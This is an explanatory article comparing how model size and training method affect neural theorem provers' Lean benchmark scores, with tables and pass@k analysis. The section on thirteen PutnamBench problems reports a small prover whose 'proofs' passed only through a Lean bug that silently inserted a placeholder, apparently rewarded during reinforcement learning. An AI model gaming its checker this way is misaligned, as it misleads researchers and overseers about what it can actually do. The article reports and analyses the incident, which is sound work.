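# Model size versus training method in neural theorem provers

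## What is compared, and how provers are scored

A neural theorem prover is a language model that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language, so that a program can check them. Most current provers write for Lean, a programming language and proof checker in which people state definitions, theorems and proofs as code. Provers range from under a billion to several hundred billion learned weights, and research teams have trained them in many ways. It is not obvious whether size or training method has more effect on how many theorems a prover can prove.

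### From statement to accepted proof

A problem from the 1988 Putnam competition, an annual mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, asks for a proof that every composite number $ab$, with $a$ and $b$ at least 2, equals $xy + xz + yz + 1$ for some positive integers $x$, $y$ and $z$. *PutnamBench* (Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives a Lean version of the problem with a proof by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

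The Lean statement sets up a goal, and each line of the proof is a tactic, a command that changes the goal or closes it. The tactic `intro` names $a$ and $b$ and records that both are at least 2. Then `use a - 1, b - 1, 1` proposes values for $x$, $y$ and $z$, which leaves two things to prove: the three values are positive, and the equation holds. `linarith`, which handles linear inequalities, proves that the values are positive. `ring`, which does routine algebra, multiplies out $(a-1)(b-1) + (a-1) + (b-1) + 1$ and gets $ab$. The language model had to choose the three values, which is the only step that takes a real idea.

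Lean turns the tactics into a full logical derivation, which a small program called the kernel checks. If anything fails, Lean returns an error and the attempt gets no credit. A prover can therefore produce thousands of attempts, nearly all wrong, without a human having to read any. But Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) stress in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that the kernel certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement. People still have to check whether that statement captures the original problem.

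Many older provers proposed one tactic at a time and searched through the possible continuations. The provers compared here mostly use whole-proof generation, in which the model writes a complete proof in one output, often after reasoning at length in ordinary language (chain-of-thought mode).

### The disagreement about size

*Kimina-Prover Preview* (Numina and Kimi teams, April 2025) reported that its prover's performance rose clearly with model size, "a trend previously unobserved" for neural theorem provers. The teams compared versions with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. They argued that earlier provers had not shown clear gains from greater size, which suggested that those systems could not use the extra capacity. That may be right, but every other prover in their results table had 7 billion parameters, so the trend may have gone unobserved partly because few people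 had looked for it.

Four months later, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued instead in *Goedel-Prover-V2* that the frontier of the field can advance "without access to extremely large models". Their 8-billion-parameter prover had just scored slightly higher than the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on a standard benchmark.

Model size is measured in parameters, or learned weights, so a "7B" model has seven billion of them. A dense model, such as either of the Goedel-Prover-V2 models, uses all its weights to produce each token (a word or fragment of a word). A mixture-of-experts model uses only a small selection of its weights for each token, called the active parameters. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 uses about 37B of its 671B parameters per token. LongCat-Flash-Prover, which *OProver* (2026) takes as a baseline, has 560B in total and 27B active.

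A model's total parameter count determines how much memory it needs and, loosely, how much it can store. The number of parameters active for each token is a better guide to the computation that token takes. The two counts can give very different comparisons. DeepSeek's prover has 84 times as many total parameters as the 8B Goedel prover, but less than five times as many active ones.

### The parts of a training recipe

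The training recipe is everything else about how a team makes a prover. It starts with a *base model*, a general language model that has already learned a good deal of mathematics and code. The Kimina team started from Qwen2.5-72B, Lin and colleagues from two sizes of the newer Qwen3, and DeepSeek from its own DeepSeek-V3-Base. Switching to a better base model of the same size is a change of recipe, even though the prover's makers may not have trained that model themselves.

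The model also needs *formalised problems*, a large stock of statements in Lean to practise on. People have written far too few by hand, so teams train a separate language model to translate problems from ordinary mathematical prose into Lean. The translations are often bad. When Lin and colleagues had people inspect a sample from existing datasets, over 80% of the unsolved problems were formalised incorrectly, and practice on those is mostly wasted.

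*Supervised fine-tuning* then trains the model to imitate example solutions. Each example pairs a problem with a proof, usually with written reasoning, and training adjusts the weights to make those outputs more probable. For the 72B Kimina prover, this was a short warm-up on about 20,000 examples, with reasoning written by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

In *expert iteration*, the prover generates its own training examples. It attempts problems that earlier rounds left unsolved, Lean checks the proofs, and the team adds the correct ones to the fine-tuning data and trains the prover again. After each round, the prover can solve somewhat harder problems.

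*Reinforcement learning from the checker* also samples proofs and runs them through Lean, but it learns from the failed proofs as well. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) samples 32 candidate proofs for each of 256 problems at every training step. A proof gets a reward of 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 otherwise. The algorithm compares each proof with the others for the same problem. If 8 of the 32 pass, the average reward is 0.25, and training makes the passing proofs more probable and the failing ones less so. If all 32 fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the comparison. For this reason, the team kept only problems that were hard for the fine-tuned model but that it could solve.

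*Distillation* trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. DeepSeek's 7B prover was trained on proofs that the 671B model had generated during reinforcement learning, and then went through reinforcement learning itself. The 1.5B and 7B Kimina provers were trained only by distillation from the 72B one. Distillation makes it hard to separate the effect of size from that of method, because a 7B prover's training data may come from a much larger model, with ten times as many parameters in Kimina's case and almost a hundred times as many in DeepSeek's.

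Not every team uses all of these stages, and some go round the loop several times.

### pass@k

Provers rarely get just one try. The usual score, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ independent attempts passes the checker. If a prover solves a given problem in a fraction $p$ of its attempts, its chance of solving it within $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If a prover solves a problem 1% of the time, a single attempt will almost certainly fail. With 32 attempts the chance of success is $1 - 0.99^{32}$, or about 27%, and with 1,024 it is above 99.99%. A score at low $k$ therefore reflects how reliably the prover solves problems, but as $k$ grows, the score comes to reflect mostly which problems the prover can solve at all. The 72B Kimina prover's score on one benchmark rose from 52.9% at $k = 1$ to 80.7% at $k = 8{,}192$ with no change to the model.

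In practice a team often draws more samples than it needs, say $n$, of which $m$ succeed, and computes

$$1 - \binom{n-m}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ samples that contain no success. The resulting estimate is unbiased, unlike the one obtained by substituting $m/n$ for $p$ in the simpler formula.

Provers compared at the same $k$ can use different amounts of computation. A token from a 72B model takes roughly ten times the computation of a token from a 7B one, and attempts vary in length. Ren and colleagues measured an average of 443 tokens per attempt for their 7B prover when it wrote proofs directly, and 4,489 in chain-of-thought mode. Self-correction, in which the prover revises a failed proof after reading Lean's error messages, makes $k$ even harder to compare, since one attempt may then contain several proofs.

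### The two benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from miniF2F and PutnamBench. *MiniF2F* (2021) introduced 488 formal statements, drawn from school and undergraduate courses and from school competitions up to the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Half of them, 244, form the test set. Of these, 130 are algebra and number theory exercises from MATH, an older collection of school problems, and only 20 are IMO problems. The 671B DeepSeek prover solved 128 of the 130 MATH problems and 10 of the 20 IMO problems. Differences in overall score among strong provers therefore depend on a few dozen hard problems.

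One problem is worth 0.41 percentage points. If the test set is a random draw from a larger pool of similar problems, the binomial standard error at a pass rate of 80% is

$$\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 244} \approx 0.026,$$

or 2.6 points. Papers tend to print something smaller. Ren and colleagues give 82.4% ± 0.6% for their large prover at 32 attempts, but that ± only covers how far the score moves when the same model tries the same problems again. Two provers that face the same 244 problems do share the luck of the draw, so the 2.6 points somewhat overstates the uncertainty in the gap between them. Even so, a gap of one point is two or three problems, and it would be unwise to build much on it.

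PutnamBench is harder. The Putnam competition sets twelve problems worth 120 points in total, and the median contestant typically scores zero. Tsoukalas and colleagues found that existing provers could solve only a handful of the benchmark's original 640 theorems. It now has 672 in Lean. Results are usually reported as counts, which also have sampling error. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) reports that the prover of the same name solves 93 problems with 2,048 independent attempts at each, against 86 for Goedel-Prover-V2 with 184 attempts and self-correction. The standard error on a count of 86 is about 9 problems. At 32 attempts per problem, Goedel-Prover-V2 solves 57 and Pythagoras-Prover 48, so which one looks better depends on the number of attempts.

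Neither miniF2F nor PutnamBench can now be used to rank the strongest systems. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, list a July 2025 result in which ByteDance's Seed-Prover solved 243 of 244 miniF2F problems. According to Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026), the company's prover had solved all 672 PutnamBench problems by August 2026, at about $74 each. Lwin (2026), in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, then solved all 672 for $4.72 each with Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose Anthropic model, in a framework that let it repeatedly compile and revise its proofs.

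These results provide little evidence about size, because the companies behind such models do not publish parameter counts. The open provers, whose sizes are known, could still improve a lot on PutnamBench. The January 2026 leaderboard in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) lists Goedel-Prover-V2 with 86 problems solved and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 with 47.

### Why scores from different papers match only roughly

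Several versions of miniF2F are in circulation, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that papers often do not specify which one they used. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) checked the whole benchmark and found 13 statements in the test half that could not be proved as written, which lowered every prover's score by 5.3 points. They also found many statements that were easier than the original problems. They corrected more than 300 statements in all and reran five provers at 32 attempts each. DeepSeek's 7B prover scored 73.4% on the original test set, 68.1% on a corrected version and 64.4% on one that restored the full competition wording. All five provers' scores fell, but their order was the same on all three versions. This gives some reassurance about rankings, but small differences between scores in different papers may not mean much.

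The teams most relevant to the question of model size used related versions of the benchmark. The Kimina team repaired eight unsolvable statements, Lin and colleagues used the repaired set, and Ren and colleagues used it with one further change to the test half. PutnamBench has also changed. Lin and colleagues describe 644 problems, Ren and colleagues 658 (of which 649 worked with their version of Lean), and *Compile to Compress* (2026) 660.

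New releases of Lean and its mathematical library rename lemmas and revise definitions, so a proof that compiles under one version can fail under the next. A prover learns the conventions of the version used in its training data. The checker itself is also occasionally wrong. A bug in Lean before version 4.20 let a few invalid proofs through.

### What each answer predicts

If model size determines success, pass rates should rise steadily with parameter count when a team trains models of several sizes with the same method. If training method determines success, provers of equal size should differ widely in pass rate, and small provers trained with newer methods should outperform large ones trained with older methods.

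Model size and training method can both matter. An 8B prover that beats an older 671B one shows that a better training method can outweigh a large difference in parameter count, but the same method might do better still in a larger model. Likewise, a steady rise in scores with size within one model family doesn't show how much a different method would have improved each model. It is more useful to compare how many points a tenfold increase in parameters adds under a fixed method with how many a change of method adds at a fixed size.

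## Provers trained by one team in several sizes

When one team trains provers in several sizes, much of the training method stays the same, so the gap between their scores is fairly direct evidence of the effect of size. Four teams have published miniF2F results at 32 attempts per problem for five families of such provers. Two of the five are Kimina families, because the Numina and Kimi teams followed their April 2025 preview with a second set of models in July.

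| Family | Parameters | miniF2F pass@32 | Log-odds gain per tenfold size, from the next smaller model (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, chain-of-thought mode | 7B | 75.6% | |
| | 671B (37B active) | 82.4% | 0.21 ± 0.11 by total parameters, 0.57 ± 0.31 by active ones |
| Kimina-Prover Preview (April 2025) | 1.5B | 56.2% | |
| | 7B | 63.1% | 0.43 ± 0.28 |
| | 72B | 68.85% | 0.25 ± 0.19 |
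| Kimina-Prover (July 2025) | 0.6B | 68.85% | |
| | 1.7B | 72.95% | 0.44 ± 0.44 |
| | 8B | 77.86% | 0.39 ± 0.31 |
| | 72B | 84.0% | 0.42 ± 0.24 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 8B | 84.6% | |
| | 32B | 88.1% | 0.50 ± 0.44 |
| Pythagoras-Prover (June 2026) | 4B | 86.07% | |
| | 32B | 89.75% | 0.39 ± 0.31 |

### How much a tenfold increase in size adds

Percentage points are a poor unit for comparing these families, because a prover at 88% has far less room to improve than one at 56%. The last column uses log-odds instead. If two models of sizes $N_1$ and $N_2$ have pass rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the gain per tenfold size is

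$$\frac{\ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2} - \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}}{\log_{10}(N_2/N_1)}.$$

For the July Kimina models, going from 8B to 72B raises the odds of success from 3.52 to 5.25, an increase of 0.40 in their natural logarithm. On a log scale, this ninefold increase in size is 0.95 of a tenfold one, so the gain per tenfold increase is 0.42. A gain of 0.4 multiplies the odds by about one and a half, which would raise a prover's success rate from 50% to 60%, or from 90% to 93%.

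The figures after ± are binomial standard errors. They are somewhat too large because both provers in a pair were tested on the same problems, but correcting them would require knowing which problems each prover solved.

The score rises at all eight steps up in size. The July Kimina steps are also almost equal, at 0.44, 0.39 and 0.42, as they would be on a straight line on this scale. That regularity is probably partly luck. The three steps amount to 10, 12 and 15 problems, and if the 0.6B model had solved three more, the first step would fall to 0.31. Lin and colleagues list the 8B model at 78.3%, one problem higher than the figure in the table, which changes the second and third steps to 0.43 and 0.39. The gain over the whole range from 0.6B to 72B is 0.42 ± 0.11. The rise is well established, but four points with errors this large don't show whether it follows a straight line or a curve.

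Families with only two sizes show a direction and a rough slope, but not the shape of the curve, since any two points lie on a line. No dense model in the table is larger than 72B, so extending the line beyond that would be a guess.

DeepSeek's family spans a wider range of sizes. Its gain is 0.21 per tenfold increase in total parameters, or 0.57 per tenfold increase in active parameters, and the dense families' gains fall between these two figures. At the July Kimina rate, a dense 7B model would have to grow to about 70B to improve as much as DeepSeek's prover does between 7B and 671B. One could read 70B as the effective size of the mixture-of-experts model, but the two DeepSeek models also differ in training, so I wouldn't rely on that estimate.

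### The gap depends on the number of attempts

The results above all use 32 attempts, and the gap changes with the number of attempts. The next table shows the larger model's lead on miniF2F in percentage points.

| Comparison | 1 attempt | 32 | 1,024 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B and 671B, chain-of-thought mode | 3.3 | 6.8 | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B and 671B, direct mode | 4.0 | 5.8 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
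| Kimina Preview 7B and 72B | 0.4 | 5.8 | 7.1 | |
| Goedel 8B and 32B | | 3.5 | 3.9 | 2.0 |

Ren and colleagues write that the gap between their two models "widens considerably" from 1 attempt to 8,192. In chain-of-thought mode it does, but nearly all the widening in percentage points comes by 32 attempts. The gap widens further after that if it is measured by the ratio of unsolved problems. The 671B model leaves 72% as many problems unsolved as the 7B model at 32 attempts, and 62% as many at 8,192 (27 problems against 44). In direct mode, where the models write the proof without reasoning first, the gap narrows after 32 attempts on either measure.

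The 7B and 72B Kimina Preview models score almost the same on a single attempt, at 52.5% and 52.94%. At 1,024 attempts, the 72B model leads by 7.07 points. (The text of *Kimina-Prover Preview* gives 7.87, which doesn't match its own table.) The 1.5B model trails the 7B by 9.9 points on a single attempt. A possible explanation is that the 7B model, by imitating the 72B model's outputs, became about as reliable on the problems it could solve, while the 72B model could still solve more problems when given many attempts.

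In Goedel-Prover-V2, by contrast, the smaller model gains more from extra attempts at high budgets. Between 1,024 and 8,192 attempts, the 8B model improves by 2.3 points, while the 32B model improves from 91.8% to 92.2%, a difference of one problem. The larger model may be running out of problems it can solve. Some of the remaining problems may have no valid proof. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, warned that the Kimina team's version of miniF2F, which Lin and colleagues also used, still contained many false statements.

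### Harder problems

The two DeepSeek models differ much more on PutnamBench than on miniF2F. In chain-of-thought mode with 1,024 attempts per problem, the 7B model solves 11 PutnamBench problems and the 671B model solves 49. The larger model's odds of solving a problem are 4.7 times the smaller one's, compared with 1.6 times on miniF2F at the same number of attempts.

Extra attempts barely help the 7B model on PutnamBench. It solves 9 problems with 32 attempts per problem, 10 with 128 and 11 with 1,024, while the 671B model solves 22, 33 and 49. A prover with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 3% chance of solving it within 32 attempts and a 64% chance within 1,024. If the 7B model had that chance on many of the problems, its count would have risen much more, so its chance per attempt must be far below one in a thousand for most of the problems it missed.

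Ren and colleagues formalised 15 recent problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. With 512 attempts, the 7B model solved one and the 671B model solved six, a similar pattern but on a tiny sample.

But the gap can be small even when pass rates are low. On the test half of ProofNet, a set of undergraduate textbook exercises, the 7B model solved 29.6% and the 671B model 37.1% with 1,024 attempts per problem. The odds ratio is only 1.4, slightly less than on miniF2F. On CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, the 7B model solved 10 and the 671B model 12 with 16 attempts per problem. Size may matter more for competition problems that need a long chain of steps than for textbook exercises, but two models and a handful of benchmarks are weak evidence for that.

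### Thirteen problems that only the small model solved

Without chain of thought, the order on PutnamBench appeared to reverse. At 1,024 attempts, the checker passed the 7B model's proofs for 23 problems and the 671B model's for 16. Thirteen of the 23 were problems the 671B model had not solved, and they raised the family's total from 49 to 62. Ren and colleagues presented this as a skill the small model had discovered through reinforcement learning. The small model's proofs often used Lean's library of facts about cardinal numbers, in particular `Cardinal.toNat` and `Cardinal.natCast_inj`, and the 671B model's did not.

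The paper printed two of these proofs. One is for a 2005 Putnam problem about an $n \times n$ matrix whose entries are all 1 or −1 and whose rows are mutually orthogonal. The task is to prove that if some $a \times b$ block of the matrix contains only 1s, then $ab \le n$. The printed proof rewrites $ab$ as a cardinal number, states that it is at most $n$, and rewrites the result back. It never uses the orthogonality of the rows. For the middle step, which is the entire problem, the proof only calls `apply?`, a command that searches the library for a result that fits.

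The day after the release, users of the Lean community's Zulip forum noticed that neither proof works. When `apply?` finds nothing that finishes the goal, it fills the gap with `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean normally prints a warning about this, but in version 4.9.0, which DeepSeek used, combining `apply?` with certain expressions, such as `Cardinal.toNat`, suppressed the warning. Lean then silently dropped the theorem, so the kernel never checked it. Forum users reproduced the fault with a one-line "proof" of `False`, which is false by definition. The fault was in Lean's front end, and later versions do not have it.

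Huajian Xin, who had worked on DeepSeek's previous prover, explained on the forum that its checker relied on Lean's warning messages, and thought the new prover's checker probably did too. If so, invalid proofs of this kind would have earned the full reward during training, and reinforcement learning would have made the model more likely to produce them.

Both printed proofs are invalid. In August 2025, forum readers reported that Ren and colleagues had updated their paper to acknowledge that the 7B model had passed several PutnamBench problems this way. They gave no exact number, so some of the 13 solutions may be genuine. If all 13 were invalid, the 7B model would have solved 10 problems to the 671B model's 16, and the reversal would disappear. That would be consistent with the other benchmarks. In direct mode, the 671B model leads on ProofNet (31.2% against 24.7% at 1,024 attempts) and,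 by one problem, on CombiBench.

The large model's results held up much better. George Tsoukalas, who maintains the PutnamBench leaderboard, ran a stricter checker on all 49 of its proofs, and every one passed. Two of the formal statements were much easier than the original problems, and the count fell to 47 after he corrected them. On miniF2F, Rute knew of one affected proof, in the validation half, which does not count towards the scores here. *ProofGate*, a 2026 audit, reports that all 635 released miniF2F proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and the 72B Kimina prover passed kernel-level checks. But DeepSeek's release contains 217 proofs for the test half, exactly the number that the 671B model solved, so these checks did not cover the 7B model's 75.6%.

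### Comparing at equal computation

At equal numbers of attempts, the larger model uses more computation. A standard approximation for the cost of generating text is

$$\text{operations} \approx 2 \times \text{active parameters} \times \text{tokens}.$$

In chain-of-thought mode, the 7B DeepSeek model averages 4,489 tokens per attempt, which takes about $6.3 \times 10^{13}$ operations. The 671B model, with 37B active parameters, averages 6,752 tokens, which takes about $5.0 \times 10^{14}$. One attempt by the large model therefore takes about as much computation as eight by the small one.

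At the smallest budget, the 7B model scores higher. Ren and colleagues don't report its score at 8 attempts, but it must be at least 62.4%, slightly above the 61.9% that the 671B model scores with one. Each extra attempt adds less to pass@k than the one before, so the score at 8 attempts can't fall below the straight line between 58.6% at 1 attempt and 75.6% at 32. The actual score is probably several points higher than this minimum.

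At larger compute budgets, the order changes and the 671B model leads. Thirty-two attempts by the 671B model take as much computation as about 254 by the 7B model. The 671B model scores 82.4% with those 32 attempts, while the 7B model scores only 79.9% with 1,024, which take four times the computation. With 8,192 attempts, or 32 times the computation, the 7B model reaches 82.0%. It then trails by one problem, so the two are effectively level at that point.

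The same calculation applies to Goedel-Prover-V2, assuming the 8B and 32B models write outputs of similar length. Each attempt by the 32B model then takes four times as much compute. With the same total compute, the 32B model scores 88.1% in 32 attempts, against 86.5% for the 8B model in 128. With 2,048 attempts it scores 92.0%, against 90.2% for the 8B model with 8,192. The larger model also leads at every budget in between, by up to about three points.

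Computation can go toward reasoning instead of a larger model. An attempt by the 671B model in direct mode takes slightly less computation than an attempt by the 7B model in chain-of-thought mode, because the direct proofs are much shorter. At 32 attempts, the 671B model scores 73.8% in direct mode and the 7B model scores 75.6% in chain-of-thought mode.

The formula leaves out training, the extra computation needed to attend to long outputs, and memory. The 671B model is at a large disadvantage on memory because the hardware has to hold all its weights.

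### The small models learned from the large ones

The main problem with the DeepSeek and Kimina comparisons is that the models in each family differ in more than size.

DeepSeek's 7B prover learned from the 671B one but started from a different model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-Base-7B, which came from the team's previous generation of provers. The team extended the amount of text this model could handle from 4,096 tokens to 32,768. Its fine-tuning data included the 671B model's outputs and short direct proofs from expert iteration. A 7B prover also helped make the first reasoning examples for the 671B model. DeepSeek-V3 broke hard problems into smaller steps, and the 7B prover proved the steps.

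The 1.5B and 7B Kimina Preview models started from Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct models, which already specialised in mathematics, while the 72B model started from a general-purpose model. The small models were trained for three passes over the 72B model's outputs, with no reinforcement learning of their own. The small July models also learned from a 72B model in the same release and started from different base models.

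These differences could bias the size gap in either direction. Learning from a larger model probably raises the small model's score above what it could reach on its own, which makes size look less important. An older base model or a missing reinforcement learning stage would lower the small model's score and make size look more important. The Kimina Preview training record gives a sense of how large such effects can be. Early in reinforcement learning, the 72B model scored about 61.8% at 32 attempts, slightly below the 63.1% that the distilled 7B model eventually reached. By the end, the 72B model had gained about seven points to reach nearly 69%. That gain is larger than the final gap of 5.75 points between the two sizes, and the 7B model gained part of the same improvement through its training data.

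Goedel-Prover-V2 and Pythagoras-Prover offer cleaner comparisons because each team put both sizes through the same sequence of stages, though the training wasn't perfectly matched. For Goedel-Prover-V2, Lin and colleagues used about 46,000 distinct inputs for reinforcement learning on the 8B model and 67,000 on the 32B. In the last stage of Pythagoras-Prover, each model trained partly on proofs it had written itself, so the larger model may have had better material. The two families' gains per tenfold increase in size are 0.50 and 0.39, close to the 0.42 of the July Kimina family. That agreement is some reason to think distillation hasn't badly distorted the Kimina slope, but the standard errors of 0.44 and 0.31 are too large to rule out a fairly large distortion.

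## Provers of similar size trained by different methods

With the same training method, a prover ten times larger gains about 0.4 in log-odds. Log-odds can also measure the effect of changing the method, if size stays fixed.

### Three 7B provers from the same starting weights

DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-Base is a 7B model with extra training on mathematics and formal proofs. Two teams built three provers from it, so the differences between the provers' scores cannot be due to parameter count or starting weights.

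| Prover | Released | Training after the base model | miniF2F pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | August 2024 | Fine-tuning on proofs, then reinforcement learning from the checker | 50.0% |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | February 2025 | Expert iteration on a much larger stock of formalised problems, no reinforcement learning | 57.6% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | April 2025 | Fine-tuning on short proofs and on the 671B model's outputs, then reinforcement learning | 75.6% |

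The rise from 50.0% to 75.6% took eight months and is a gain of 1.13 in log-odds. At the July Kimina rate of 0.42 per tenfold increase in size, a prover would have to be almost 500 times as large to gain as much, if the trend held that far.

Some of the last jump has other causes. The first two scores predate the Kimina team's repairs to miniF2F. When Ospanov and colleagues ran the newest of the three provers on the original test set, it scored 73.4%, so the repairs explain perhaps two points. The newest prover also generates far more text per attempt. In direct mode, without reasoning first, it scores 68.0%, which reduces its lead over Goedel-Prover-SFT from 18 points to about ten.

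It also had help from a much larger prover. Goedel-Prover-SFT's training proofs came from 7B provers, although larger models translated its practice problems into Lean. The 7.6-point gap between the first two rows is the best estimate here of how much the training method adds when no large prover supplies the proofs.

Kimina's 72B prover improved from 68.85% in the April preview to 84.0% in the July release, a gain of 0.87 in log-odds. The smallest July model, with 0.6B parameters, tied the preview at 68.85%, but it learned from a 72B model, so the tie does not mean that small models alone could have reached that score. If the team changed its copy of the benchmark between releases, a revision as large as its earlier repairs to eight statements could account for about three points of the July scores.

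### How Goedel-Prover-V2 was made

Lin and colleagues first trained a formaliser, a model that translates ordinary mathematics into Lean, to supply problems for their prover. They started its training with 50,000 Lean statements that Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, had written along with its reasoning. In each later round, the formaliser translated more problems. Lean checked the syntax, and a language model judged whether the translation kept the original meaning. The team used only the statements that passed both tests in the next round of training. On 300 competition problems, the finished formaliser produced 228 acceptable translations, compared with 161 for the Kimina team's formaliser.

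To get the first proofs, the team ran both sizes of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on a large set of statements and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on the results. It then collected examples of self-correction, some from the newly fine-tuned models and others from the 671B DeepSeek prover, which ran on 144 Nvidia H100 chips.

The next stage added new problems of graded difficulty, neither too easy nor too hard for the prover to learn from. One technique uses failed proofs, which may still split a theorem into sensible smaller goals. Lean's `extract_goal` tactic turns an unfinished goal into a separate theorem. This theorem may be false, so the team also added its negation. The other technique uses Qwen3-32B to write, in ordinary language, easier versions of problems the prover failed and harder versions of those it solved. The formaliser translates these into Lean, and a language model filters out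 trivial or false problems.

The last training stage was reinforcement learning. The team asked the model for a complete proof in half of the inputs and for a first repair in the other half. They used only problems that the model solved in some, but no more than 75%, of its attempts.

Late in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the team noticed that pass@1 kept rising while pass@32 fell. This can happen when a model settles on one approach to each problem: if that approach fails, it fails 32 times. To restore some variety, the team averaged the weights from before and after training:

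$$\theta_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.7$, for example, a weight that training had moved from 0.10 to 0.20 would become 0.17. The team averaged the weights after the later rounds of fine-tuning and again after reinforcement learning.

### The 8B prover against the 671B one

The 8B model scored 84.6% on miniF2F at 32 attempts, against 82.4% for DeepSeek's 671B prover. This gap of 2.2 points, or about five problems, is smaller than the standard error of either score, which is about 2.4 points. At 8,192 attempts the scores are 90.2% and 88.9%, a gap of three problems. These gaps are too small to show that the 8B model is better, but it is still striking that such a small model performs about as well as the 671B prover.

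The difference is clearer on PutnamBench, although that comparison uses the 32B model. With 32 attempts, the 32B model solved 43 problems (the paper's introduction gives 44), while DeepSeek's 671B prover solved 22. With self-correction and 184 attempts, the 32B model solved 86. Each of those attempts can include an original proof and two repairs, for a maximum of 552 proofs. DeepSeek's prover solved 47 problems with 1,024 attempts.

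The two provers use similar amounts of computation per token, with 32B and 37B active parameters. But Goedel-Prover-V2's outputs are long. *Pythagoras-Prover* reports that they average about 18,000 tokens for the first proof and 22,000 and 24,000 for the two repairs. Some of Goedel-Prover-V2's advantage may therefore come from longer reasoning, which requires more computation, as extra parameters do.

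### How a 4B model reached 86%

Pythagoras-Prover-4B, released in June 2026, scored 86.07% with half as many parameters as Goedel's smaller model. It started from Qwen3-4B, and its makers put most of their effort into the training examples.

The team first translated a large collection of ordinary mathematics problems into Lean, but found verified proofs for only 28.1% of the statements. They used Lean's error messages to sort the failures into seven types, such as confusing integers with natural numbers or citing a lemma that does not exist. Language models then wrote a simpler problem around the step that had gone wrong, and the team found proofs for 79.2% of these problems. This work, together with variants of competition problems, produced roughly 800,000 verified examples.

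The team fine-tuned on easy examples before hard ones, limiting each to 8,192 tokens. When the reasoning and proof together exceeded that limit, the team kept only the proof. The 4B model scored 79.10% after fine-tuning, and a round of reinforcement learning added little to that score.

The larger gain came from what the team calls Augmented Lean Formalisation. A 27B model rewrote each known statement in five ways: it simplified it, generalised it, proposed a related lemma, isolated one proof step, and restated it. The prover then wrote one proof for each new statement, and the team trained it on the resulting examples, about two million. Lean did not check most of these proofs. In a random sample of 2,000, 12.2% were invalid, but the score still rose by seven points, or 17 problems.

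The 4B Pythagoras prover leads Goedel's 8B model by only about four problems in the published scores, but a problem-by-problem comparison makes the lead more convincing. When the Pythagoras team reran both models, the 4B solved every problem that Goedel's 8B solved, plus seven more. Two equally good provers would produce a split that lopsided about once in 64 tries.

A small model could reach such a score by training on problems very similar to the test set. The Pythagoras team removed overlapping examples and tested the provers on altered versions of the miniF2F statements. Its 4B model fell by 2.9 points to 83.2%, while Goedel's 32B fell by 4.5 to 83.6%. This is evidence against simple memorisation, although the team altered the statements with the same technique it used to produce its training data, which probably favours the Pythagoras models.

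### Large models as teachers

These results show only that a good prover can run without a large model, since training it may still depend on one. Goedel-Prover-V2's first proofs and much of its self-correction data came from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, including the 671B version.

*Pythagoras-Prover* describes its verified examples as the work of mostly open models with 30B parameters or fewer, plus one of 235B. This is a fair account of the models the team ran, but it omits their origins. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B generated the proofs, and Goedel's formaliser, which had started from Claude's translations, generated the Lean statements. A chain therefore runs from the 671B DeepSeek prover through Goedel's 32B model to the 4B model. In the last stage, however, the 4B model learned from its own proofs, after the team had tried using its 32B model as the teacher and found training unstable.

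Goedel's 8B model at least equals the 671B prover on miniF2F, so these small provers are not just copies of their teachers. Lean also rejects wrong proofs, so a weaker teacher could in principle supply equally good examples by making more attempts. On the hard problems in PutnamBench, however, DeepSeek's 7B prover solved less than a quarter as many as the 671B, with 1,024 attempts at each problem. A small teacher might therefore rarely find the proofs that a student would learn most from. Measuring how much this matters would require repeating the Goedel recipe with only small models as teachers.

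### The same provers in another team's tests

A table in *daVinci-Prover* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows DeepSeek's 671B model beating Goedel's 8B model on miniF2F, 82.4% to 79.4%, which reverses the well-known result. On ProofNet, the 671B model leads even Goedel's 32B model, 30.5% to 22.0%.

The dagger beside these figures means that Zhu and colleagues did not re-evaluate them under their own protocol, and every 32-attempt score in the table has one. The same numbers appear in *OProver*. The OProver team reran the Goedel models and DeepSeek's 7B model but took the 671B model's scores from earlier reports.

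| Prover, 32 attempts | miniF2F | ProofNet | ProverBench | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, rerun | 73.9% | 18.1% | 45.7% | 1.5% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, rerun | 79.4% | 17.3% | 48.6% | 0.7% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, rerun | 85.8% | 22.0% | 51.0% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, earlier reports | 82.4% | 30.5% | 52.9% | 3.3% |

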